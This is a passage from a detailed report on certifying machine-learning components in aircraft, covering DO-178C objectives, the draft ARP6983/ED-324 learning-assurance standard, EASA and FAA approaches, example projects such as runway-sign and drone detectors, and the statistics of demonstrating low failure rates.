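Unintended behaviour is therefore hard to locate. The `test_mode` switch stood out because it was the only condition without a requirement. A network that has learned to treat white wings as cloud has no extra line of code or spare weight that would reveal this. An auditor looking for weights that don't trace to a requirement would find that none of them do, which wouldn't help to identify the dangerous behaviour. The FAA adds that failure mode and effects analysis also becomes difficult, because it may be impossible to identify the network's anomalous behaviour.

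### Which objectives survive

The next table groups the main objectives by how well they work for a frozen network. It draws mostly on two analyses by Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel (Technical University of Munich) and Johann Schumann (KBR, at a NASA research centre). The middle column gives the lowest level at which each objective applies.

| Objective | Applies from | With a trained network |
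|---|---|---|
| Plans, configuration control and quality assurance | D | Unchanged |
| The program runs correctly on the target computer and meets its time limits | D | Unchanged |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | D | Achievable, but a pass may mean a success rate over many images |
| The code complies with the low-level requirements | C | Unchanged, if the trained network counts as those requirements |
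| The low-level requirements are accurate and consistent | C | Reviewers can't judge weights by reading them, so testing has to replace the review |
| The team reports low-level requirements that it added itself | C | Nobody can list everything the network has learned |
| The low-level requirements trace to the high-level ones | C | Not achievable |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | C | No accepted measure exists |
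| Tests cover the structure of the code | C | Achievable, but almost meaningless |

Configuration control means that the team can identify and reproduce every version of what it built. It matters more for a network than for an ordinary program, since a changed data set can change the behaviour without anyone editing a line of code. Timing may even be easier to check, because a typical network does much the same arithmetic for every image. (Graphics processors with many cores, which often run such networks, are a certification problem of their own.)

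The objectives that a trained network can still meet mainly show that the aircraft runs the same network the developers trained, not that training produced a good one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three errors that training can leave in a network, any of which would remain in a perfect copy on the aircraft's computer. The type of model may be unable to represent the right answer closely enough, the training data may be an unrepresentative sample, or the training program may stop before it finds the best weights.

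### The 2021 statement of concerns

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee published its own assessment, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), on 30 April 2021. According to SAE International, it reviews the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they suit a typical machine-learning project, and outlines what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conclusion that traditional assurance methods are not enough on their own.

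Several of the committee's concerns go beyond code. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, and designers and users may be unable to explain what a system does. A conventional component may also have to act on an output that is only probably right. In the aircraft-detecting system, for example, the tracker has to handle a detection with a confidence of 0.6.

Delseny and colleagues, who come mainly from French aviation, rail and car companies and research institutes, had published a similar list a month earlier. Their seven main challenges include data quality, explainability, and specifying the intended behaviour. The agreement suggests that these problems aren't peculiar to aircraft, but the two lists aren't fully independent, because some members of the French group also worked with the EUROCAE committee.

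The statement of concerns established that the existing standards had gaps, but not whether those gaps would stop every project. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel noted that it gave no details about individual objectives, and set out to check those objectives.

### The case for certifying a Level D network now

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that existing methods are enough for a Level D network to meet every applicable objective in DO-178C, its hardware equivalent DO-254, and ARP4754.

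They assume a frozen network trained by supervised learning, with conventional software around it that goes through DO-178C as usual. They also move training out of the software process. System engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished design. The network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can code directly, so it counts as low-level requirements. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows something similar when engineers design software as an executable model.

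The objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage begin at Level C, so at Level D the team doesn't have to trace or review the weights, or show that the tests cover them. The team writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, has colleagues review them, and tests the software in normal and abnormal conditions. It also has to show that every requirement has a test and that the program works on the target computer.

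One fragile step in this argument is that Dmitriev and colleagues do not treat a network's weights as parameter data items. DO-178C uses that category for files, such as configuration tables, that change the software's behaviour without changing its code, and weights in a separate file seem to fit. If a regulator insisted on the category, the team would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, even at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network, so the argument would fail at Level D too. A developer could build the weights into the program instead, but the weights and the danger would be the same.

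Otherwise the argument seems sound, and it holds networks to the same standard as other software. An ordinary Level D program can also contain lines that no test has exercised, and regulators accept this because a failure would have only minor effects. Meeting every Level D objective is therefore little evidence that anyone understands the network. The argument does not extend to Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

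### The runway-sign trial

The three researchers then tried the method on the version of their sign reader that only informs a pilot. The requirements included processing each image within 100 milliseconds and finding more than 95% of the signs. They generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator and kept 500 of them. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test set, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that it could meet all the necessary Level D objectives.

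The 99% is probably too high as an estimate of performance in use. The network at first did worse than expected on the simulated test images, so the researchers studied its failures, corrected the data and retrained it. After several rounds, the test images were no longer an independent test. The study also calls the score "precision", which normally means the share of detections that are correct, but it measures the share of real signs that the network found. A network could therefore score well while also reporting signs that weren't there. Separate tests did include images without signs, but they also accepted "no detection" as a correct answer when a real sign was hard to see.

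None of this breaks a Level D rule. The standard requires a test for each requirement, and the researchers covered each of theirs with at least one real image. The standard doesn't specify how many images are enough or how many should be real, and the researchers leave that question for later work.

### Attempts to go further

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, raised the system to Level C by changing its design. Two different networks examine each image, and a conventional program compares their answers. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or place it in positions too far apart, the program marks the output invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs only Level D assurance.

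The researchers analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. The project met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks rather than the finished program. The researchers used the two-network design to justify the other five, which include traceability and statement coverage. The design compensates for the missing evidence but doesn't supply it.

How well it compensates depends on whether the networks make different mistakes. The researchers used different network designs, programming languages and developers, and generated the images with two flight simulators. However, both sets of images follow the same data requirements, which cover three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, but not night. If both networks miss the same sign in the dark, the comparison program finds no disagreement.

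The limit on disagreement is also quite loose. The program measures the overlap between the two boxes drawn around a sign, as a share of the total area they cover, and accepts anything above 0.32. The researchers chose that figure to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to meet a particular level of safety. It is also unclear whether EASA would accept lower assurance for each network, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency won't reduce a learned component's assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system.

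The FAA has accepted a means of compliance for one real Level D network, which supports the view that Level D is within reach. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins also had to describe the intended operating conditions, the training data and the training process, and to provide evidence of performance, so the acceptance didn't rest on the old objectives alone. The case was easier than most because engineers can presumably check the network against the original algorithm, and no such reference exists for recognising a glider.

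For the most critical software, some researchers no longer try to fit the network into DO-178C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, keeps the standard for conventional components but uses a different argument for the network. The study's hypothetical system lines an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Under that argument, the developers must show that the intended behaviour is right, that the network implements it correctly, and that anything else in the network has no unacceptable effect.

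In DO-178C, traceability and coverage provide much of the evidence for that last property. Paul and colleagues accept that engineers can't always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Instead, they call for a safety assessment that identifies the network's possible failures, and for a requirement to handle each one, either in the network or in the system that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the position corrections based on three cameras all disagree for ten cycles in a row. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. The argument therefore depends heavily on hazard analysis, in which even the same analyst can get different results on different attempts.

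## Assuring the training process: ARP6983/ED-324 and the European rules

Reviewers can't trace a network's weights back to its requirements, so the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE proposes to examine the training instead. Its draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, relies on learning assurance. This is planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model meets its requirements and performs well on data it was not trained on. EASA's guidance uses the same concept. The committee presented its seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025, and the final text may differ.

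### The machine-learning constituent

The draft applies to the machine-learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity for assurance. In the aircraft-detecting system, the constituent would include the neural network, the program that cuts each image into tiles, and the program that turns the network's raw numbers into boxes. It would exclude the tracker, because the network can run without one.

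Aviation standards divide a system into items, which are pieces of software developed under DO-178C or hardware developed under DO-254. The constituent is a level between the system and the items. It can contain several items, for example if the tiling program runs on an ordinary processor and the network on a graphics processor. It can also be part of one item, for example if programmers combine the network and the tracker in a single program. An auditor then has to know exactly where the constituent ends, because different rules apply on each side.

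The existing standards still apply above and below this layer. System engineers assess hazards and allocate requirements under ARP4761 and ARP4754, and programmers follow DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new layer to DO-297, which covers computers shared by several aircraft systems. Dmitriev and colleagues also placed training at system level but relied on existing rules for it, whereas the draft adds rules written for training.

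Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. The ARP6983/ED-324 draft and EASA's guidance use a W, which is two Vs joined together. The first V ends with a trained and verified model, and the second ends with that model working in the aircraft.

In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, committee members Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with their own list of learning-assurance objectives. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the list. Documents written for other purposes were bound to do badly, but the result suggests that the committee had no finished process to copy.

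### Turning flight conditions into requirements

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues describe following part of an earlier draft while developing a system similar to the aircraft-detecting camera. Their system detects drones from the ground, using radar to find objects and a camera to confirm what they are. Despite its title, the paper does not report an approval.

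The process starts with the operational design domain of the whole system. Experts wrote scenarios for the drone detector, such as a drone half a metre wide approaching from the left on a clear winter afternoon. The team turned these into limits on the type and size of drone, the surroundings, the light and the time of day. It then wrote a second set of limits for the constituent in terms of image properties, such as the object's size in pixels, its position and the average brightness.

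The aircraft-detecting camera would need the same conversion. Suppose its image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 80 degrees, or 50 pixels per degree. A light aircraft 11 metres across fills about 0.2 degrees at two miles, so it is about ten pixels wide. The system requirement to detect a light aircraft at two miles therefore becomes a requirement to detect aircraft ten pixels wide. An auditor would expect to see both sets of limits and the calculation that connects them.

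Developers must also list edge cases, which are rare conditions the data must include, and outliers, which they deliberately leave out. For the drone detector, a drone painted green to hide against grass was an edge case. Distant aeroplanes were outliers, and Belcaid and colleagues suggested making them rarer by not installing the system near airports. An auditor should check the list of outliers closely. If the developers of the aircraft-detecting camera classed a white glider over snow as an outlier, no later step would require the network to detect it. Each outlier therefore needs a restriction to keep it from occurring in service.

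The constituent's requirements also set numerical performance targets. The drone detector had to classify at least 90% of nearby objects and 80% of distant ones correctly, give false alarms less than 20% of the time, and produce an answer within 50 milliseconds. Another requirement, as printed, is that the rate of drones *not* missed must be below 20%, so a network that missed nearly every drone would meet it. Belcaid and colleagues obviously meant the opposite. The draft includes a separate validation process to check that the requirements are correct and complete, which should catch this kind of error.

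### Collecting and dividing the images

Developers next specify what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be, and then check the data against that specification. Belcaid and colleagues found a serious fault this way. They had required drones to be spread evenly across the image, but about 70% of the objects in their first data set were in a small area at the centre. A network trained on those images might have learned to detect drones only in the middle and missed one entering from the side.

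The team corrected this by surrounding each photograph with background images and cutting out a window at a random position, so that the drone could appear anywhere. They also varied the brightness and rotated some images, and the final data set was more than three times the size of the original. This is good evidence for the process, because the team found the problem by plotting positions rather than waiting for a network to fail. But moving a drone around the picture doesn't add new kinds of drone, so a larger data set made this way may still contain too little variety.

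For the aircraft-detecting camera, an auditor would see how many images cover each combination of conditions, the labelling instructions, and the results of label checks. Each image should have a record of its source and any alterations. If a program labels the images, the auditor would also ask who checks the labels. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is reliable) if people fully and independently verify its output.

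Training data that matches ordinary flying can still prepare a model poorly for avoiding collisions. Most aircraft a pilot sees are passing at a safe distance, so a data set with the same proportions would contain few aircraft approaching head-on. The data specification should set a minimum number of head-on views, even if that makes them more common in training than in the air.

The developers then divide the images into training, test and validation sets. They need the validation set to choose between candidate models. (This use of "validation" is unrelated to validating requirements, which is also part of the draft process.) Belcaid and colleagues divided their images after making the altered copies, and they don't report whether they kept all the copies of a photograph in the same set. If they didn't, the test set may have included drones that were also in the training set.

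Video from an aircraft creates the same problem, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. The developers should assign whole flights rather than individual frames to each set. The auditor would then see a list of flights and a log of everyone who used the test set before the final test.

### Training and verifying the model

During training, the main artefact is a record detailed enough for another engineer to reproduce the model. It should identify the version of the data, the network's design, the training settings and the software, and explain why the developers chose that design. For example, Belcaid and colleagues tried two kinds of network with similar accuracy and rejected one because it was too slow.

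EASA expects applicants to identify the training software and hardware, and to qualify both if they want to use the training process as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would prefer that applicants rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model it produces. This is sensible because a carefully documented training run can still produce a bad model.

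Model verification checks the finished network against its requirements, using the test set. EASA also expects evidence that small changes to an input, such as slight blurring, don't cause large changes in the output. Another objective is a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than in testing. For the aircraft-detecting camera, the auditor would see the overall score, the results for each kind of light and ground, a list of the missed aircraft, and an open problem report for every known weakness the developers haven't corrected.

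MLEAP, a research project initiated by EASA and funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, looked for practical ways to meet the objectives for data completeness, generalisation and robustness. Airbus Protect led the project, with the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA reports that the team tried methods on speech transcription for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and image-based maintenance inspection. The project's final report, published in May 2024, recommends a development process based on the W-shaped learning assurance process.

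With these records, an auditor can trace the requirement to detect a ten-pixel aircraft to the images that contain such aircraft, and then to the network's score on them, but still not to the network's weights. This is weaker than tracing a requirement to a line of code, because the score doesn't show what rule the network learned. The records would still show that a team had trained only on images taken in summer, provided that the requirements mention snow.

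### From the trained model to the aircraft

After verification, the model is still a set of files for the training software, and programmers have to convert it into a form an aircraft's computer can run. Belcaid and colleagues copied the structure of their network by hand into a text file and exported the weights to a second file. Darknet, an open-source program, then generated code from both files. A mistake in the handwritten file could have produced a different network from the one they had tested.

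The team first generated C code for an ordinary processor. The code closely resembled the description of the network, so it was easy to trace, but it ran too slowly. Code for a graphics processor was fast enough, running one layer in about 7% of the time, but it relied on a library whose source code NVIDIA doesn't publish. The team therefore wrote its own version of the library's main calculation. This version was slower than NVIDIA's, but an auditor could read it. Even then, the team couldn't trace the code into NVIDIA's drivers and hardware.

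An auditor could also question whether the published timings meet the 50-millisecond limit. The fastest version took 15 milliseconds, apparently for one tile, and the system divides an image of the most distant area into eight tiles. Processing them one after another would take 120 milliseconds. Belcaid and colleagues state that they met the limit, so it may apply to each tile separately. However, the limit should cover the whole image, because a drone could be in any of the tiles.

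Part of the speed came from storing numbers with half the usual precision, which can slightly alter a network's outputs. If the tracker accepts detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, a glider that scored 0.502 during testing might score 0.498 in the aircraft and be rejected. EASA expects developers to document each conversion and demonstrate that it didn't make the model worse. The auditor would see the outputs of the original and converted networks for the same images, with an agreed limit on the differences.

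Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can make this comparison only after putting the items together, not by testing each one separately. If engineers replace the computer later, they have to analyse which evidence is still valid. Graphics processors bring further difficulties, which Cima and colleagues analysed against EASA's existing guidance in an appendix.

During integration, engineers connect the constituent to the tracker and the display or flight computer, and test the system against its original requirements. The artefacts are mostly conventional, such as results from flights towards another aircraft and updates to the hazard log. The team might discover at this stage that the pattern of the network's misses doesn't fit the tracker's rule for confirming a track. The draft leaves this part of the safety assessment largely to existing methods, so good learning assurance can't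 make up for a poor hazard analysis.

### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue covers only frozen, supervised models, in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in ground-based air traffic equipment. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment to show that the function is no higher than DAL C. The committee describes that limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

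Whether the ceiling excludes a function also depends on the kind of aircraft. EUROCAE notes that a catastrophic failure requires DAL A on a large passenger aircraft, but may require only DAL C on many small general-aviation aircraft. The standard might therefore cover a steering camera on a four-seat aeroplane but exclude the same camera on an airliner. Fewer people are at risk in the smaller aircraft, but its pilot could depend just as heavily on the network.

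Leaving out human factors is a bigger problem for the version with a cockpit display. Its lower assurance level is reasonable only if the pilot keeps looking outside, and the document doesn't explain how to show that pilots will. Because the document also excludes information security, developers need another method for protecting the training data from tampering. The committee has set up subgroups for both subjects and plans a second issue covering more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

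### A long argument and a moving date

The committee has been working on the text for years. In December 2023, about 40 members met in Brazil and more than 100 joined online to review draft 5B. SAE Update (2024) reported excellent progress in resolving conflicting views. Even so, the first SAE ballot did not close until 7 April 2025, and it drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened its own consultation on 1 August and received extensive comments from across the industry.

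Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main disagreements, though the published accounts don't sort the comments by subject. Members couldn't agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B. EASA worried that the document would arrive too late to support its new rules, and insisted that it cover air traffic services as well as aircraft. The FAA objected to the document's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished model.

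The standard had not appeared by the beginning of December 2026. Its target date had moved from June to the third quarter and then to 31 December. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists a meeting on 7 December and also gives the end of the year as the target for reports on human factors and information security. The collection of worked examples is now due in June 2027 instead of the second quarter of 2026, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without official examples for about six months.

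### EASA's parallel route

Without waiting for the committee, EASA published the 283-page second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper is not definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant will deal with a new issue. As in the committee's draft, EASA initially accepts only supervised learning and nothing at DAL A or B.

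Besides learning assurance, the concept paper covers ethics, security, human factors and ways of reducing any remaining risk. Developers and auditors need to be able to explain how a model behaves, and pilots need explanations that help them use its output. EASA sorts applications into levels by the role people still have in them.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Example with the aircraft-detecting camera |
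|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Counts traffic for a later study |
| 1 | Assists a person | Shows nearby aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | Acts automatically under a person's oversight | Turns the aircraft while a pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Turns an aircraft that nobody is watching |

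These levels are separate from the DAL. The level describes how people and the system share the work, while the DAL depends on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 display could therefore need stricter software assurance than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lights.

EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA has to adapt to aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the rulemaking, bases it on the second issue of the concept paper. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, which could eventually provide a way to meet the rules.

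Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable because people can't understand or track them. Read strictly, this would rule out most neural networks. EASA is more flexible and expects additional safety measures where the model can't be fully explained. For the camera with a display, a pilot can check a box on the screen by looking out of the window, which is probably more useful than an explanation of the weights. But the pilot has no box to check when the network misses an aircraft.

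Ryan reported that six months after the consultation closed, EASA still had to respond to the comments. EASA had also not yet issued the second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, although Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, had reported that it would do so in 2026.

EASA released a draft of the concept paper's third issue on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user may not be present. Its scope therefore extends well beyond that of the first issue of ED-324. A company that wants to use reinforcement learning can read EASA's draft objectives, but it has no agreed industry process for meeting them. The committee's analysis of that gap is due in June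 2027.

### The FAA's position

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of machine-learning systems can't rely on traditional aviation design assurance. When existing methods can't solve a problem, the agency uses an issue paper to record how the applicant will show compliance in that project.

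In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as the model's precision, its behaviour, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. The definition of behaviour is odd because it counts anything the model does within its operational design domain as intended and anything it does outside as unintended. By this definition, missing a glider at noon in clear weather is intended behaviour, although it would also count towards the expected error.

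The two networks with different training data show why the FAA's objection to ED-324 matters. An auditor of the development process would see that one team's images were much less varied. An evaluator who tested only the finished networks would find the difference if the tests included snow. But the auditor could also approve a network that missed white gliders even though its training data seemed varied. A standard therefore needs both kinds of evidence. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the FAA's list includes data completeness and ED-324 requires tests of the model.

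Some in industry would put even more weight on results. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who would verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. This works well when evaluators can test the important situations, but less well for the aircraft-detecting camera, because nobody can test every combination of aircraft, light and background. The training records help to show which combinations need more testing.

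*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report released in June 2026, calls for new AI-specific standards. This recommendation is advice to the FAA, not agency policy. The research ended in September 2024, before the committee presented its seventh draft, so the recommendation does not evaluate that draft. The report also assesses run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation and switches to a safe alternative if necessary.

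### Projects that have used the methods

The clearest approval so far is the FAA's issue paper for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed at low risk. The evidence it submitted was much the same as what ED-324 would require. The issue paper can support several equipment approvals, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a DAL C camera.

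PilotEye, the traffic detector from Daedalean and Avidyne, would be a better test. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. The company later moved the date to the end of 2025, and no approval appears to have been announced since. EASA has applied its concept paper to early applications from several manufacturers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

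The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the existing specifications for small aircraft inadequate for machine learning and draws on EASA's framework to supplement them. A special condition lets a regulator set extra requirements without waiting for a general rule.

The FAA has also authorised Aperture, a system from Universal Avionics that combines cameras, sensors and machine learning to help with tasks such as obstacle detection and taxiing. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reports that the company can begin serial production. The report doesn't explain which functions use machine learning or how the FAA assessed them, so the authorisation is not evidence that learning assurance works.

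## How much evidence would show that a learned function is safe enough

Good records of the data and training can show that developers worked carefully, but an official who has to accept the risk of a mid-air collision also needs to know how often the finished function will fail. Testing can show this when the permitted failure rate is fairly high, but the rates regulators set for the most critical functions would require an impractical amount of testing.

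### The rule of three

Suppose a function fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a function failing at rate p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

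The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If each hour of running counts as a trial, it gives these figures:

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

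*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) roughly matches these rates to DAL C, B and A, but warns that the levels involve more than failure rates. Any failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. In an example from *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

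Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for some time without failing. They found that the observer should give it an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion trouble-free hours must therefore first watch a billion of them, or start with a strong belief that the system is good. Littlewood and Strigini did not think a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

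All this applies to ordinary software too. Nobody has shown by testing that a DAL A program fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept requirements, reviews and traceability instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Much of the traceability evidence isn't available for a trained network, so its measured performance has to support more of the safety claim.

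A good development process can't supply all the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a method has succeeded all n times it has been used, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product would still have a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, and fewer than ten products developed with learning assurance have been approved so far.

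### What counts as a trial

Suppose testers have 100,000 images from 40 flights, each image showing one approaching aircraft, and the network finds the aircraft in every image. If each image were an independent trial, they could claim a miss rate below 3 in 100,000. But frames from one flight are nearly identical, so the testers have only 40 independent trials and can claim only that the network misses the aircraft in at least one image on fewer than about 7% of flights.

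Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained networks to find cars in laser scans from two public data sets. They tested whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition also held in another, such as rain or greater distance. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted each scan as independent, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording as one trial. In every condition, a 1% limit required at least 299 clean recordings to tune the detector and 368 more to test it. The larger data set had 150 validation recordings in total.

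The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Patel and Jung studied a detector tuned in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% of those it accepted. They found that in rain this share rose to about 17%, averaged over scans. A common score for how well a detector's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rose slightly, so an engineer watching only that score would have seen no problem. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

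One remedy is to assign a probability to each combination of conditions in the operational design domain and draw test cases at random. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how this gives testers a clear stopping point. According to the paper, however, collecting enough labelled data is usually very time-consuming, and existing test cases often follow a different distribution. The result can also be no more reliable than the assumed probabilities.

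The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time again. The argument is stronger for a network, since retraining can change many unrelated answers. If a company retrains its model every month, it never has more than a month of evidence about the version in use.

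### From errors per image to failures per hour

A network's accuracy on images doesn't give the failure rate of the system that uses it. Delseny and colleagues illustrate part of the difference with a pedestrian detector that fails once in every 1,000 cases. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

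For the aircraft-detecting camera, the useful unit is an encounter, which lasts from when the other aircraft comes within range until it is too late to turn. The number of collision courses missed per hour is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the share the system misses. The next table assumes one collision course in 10,000 flight hours, the invented figure from the discussion of MIL-STD-882E.

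| Permitted missed collision courses per hour | Share of encounters the system may miss | Independent encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The numbers are much smaller because testers can stage encounters one after another instead of waiting for them. Butler and Finelli found the same effect for systems that rarely receive an input. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one with a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They didn't pursue this because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. The saving depends on knowing how often encounters occur. Near a gliding club they might be ten times as common, so the system could miss only a tenth as large a share of them.

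False alarms don't have this advantage, because the camera can produce one at any moment. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make fewer than one error in 1,000 hours. The tracker reduces false alarms by requiring repeated detections, but a mark on the lens could cause the same false detection in image after image.

Repeated errors cause the same difficulty in the step from images to encounters. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works out this step for a camera system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs. The system receives 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis permits two missed signs in 10,000. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, well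 within the limit. But if the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and never misses the others, its accuracy per image is the same, and the system fails to confirm 10% of signs, about 2,000 times as many.

The paper acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, and says that developers must verify the finished system on data that reflect this. By the rule of three, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs during taxiing, all successful, even though a failure of the function would have only minor effects.

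### Testing on unfamiliar data

Several methods could give more assurance than ordinary testing. One is to test a network on data unlike its training data. Lohn recommends this because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, but aircraft will encounter scenes that aren't in that collection. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell gradually as inputs became less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to the decline in people's performance.

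If that holds for the aircraft detector, testers could photograph light, moderate and heavy haze and estimate the results in between. The average could still hide a sudden drop for one kind of aircraft, such as white gliders. The method measures how much performance falls in the conditions the testers chose, but not how often those conditions occur, and it can't cover conditions they didn't think of. Each condition also needs its own trials, so the method doesn't reduce their number. Patel and Jung had too few rainy recordings to show that any of the limits they tried had been met.

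### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks for a generalisation bound, which in its classical form limits a network's error on new data to its error on the training data plus a margin. The margin shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the network. Delseny and colleagues show that for a network with a complexity of 100,000 on the usual scale, a margin of 10⁻⁵ requires around 10¹⁵ training examples. A camera taking ten images a second would need about three million years to collect them.

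With realistic amounts of data, the classical bounds on error often exceed 100%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains. Newer methods give tighter bounds by measuring how briefly a model can be described instead of counting its weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to large language models by describing only the changes from the last stage of training. However, a non-vacuous bound is only better than trivial, which is far from guaranteeing at most one failure in 1,000. *Position* (2025) adds that some of the tightest bounds may mostly measure how well the model was compressed, not why the original network performs well on new data.

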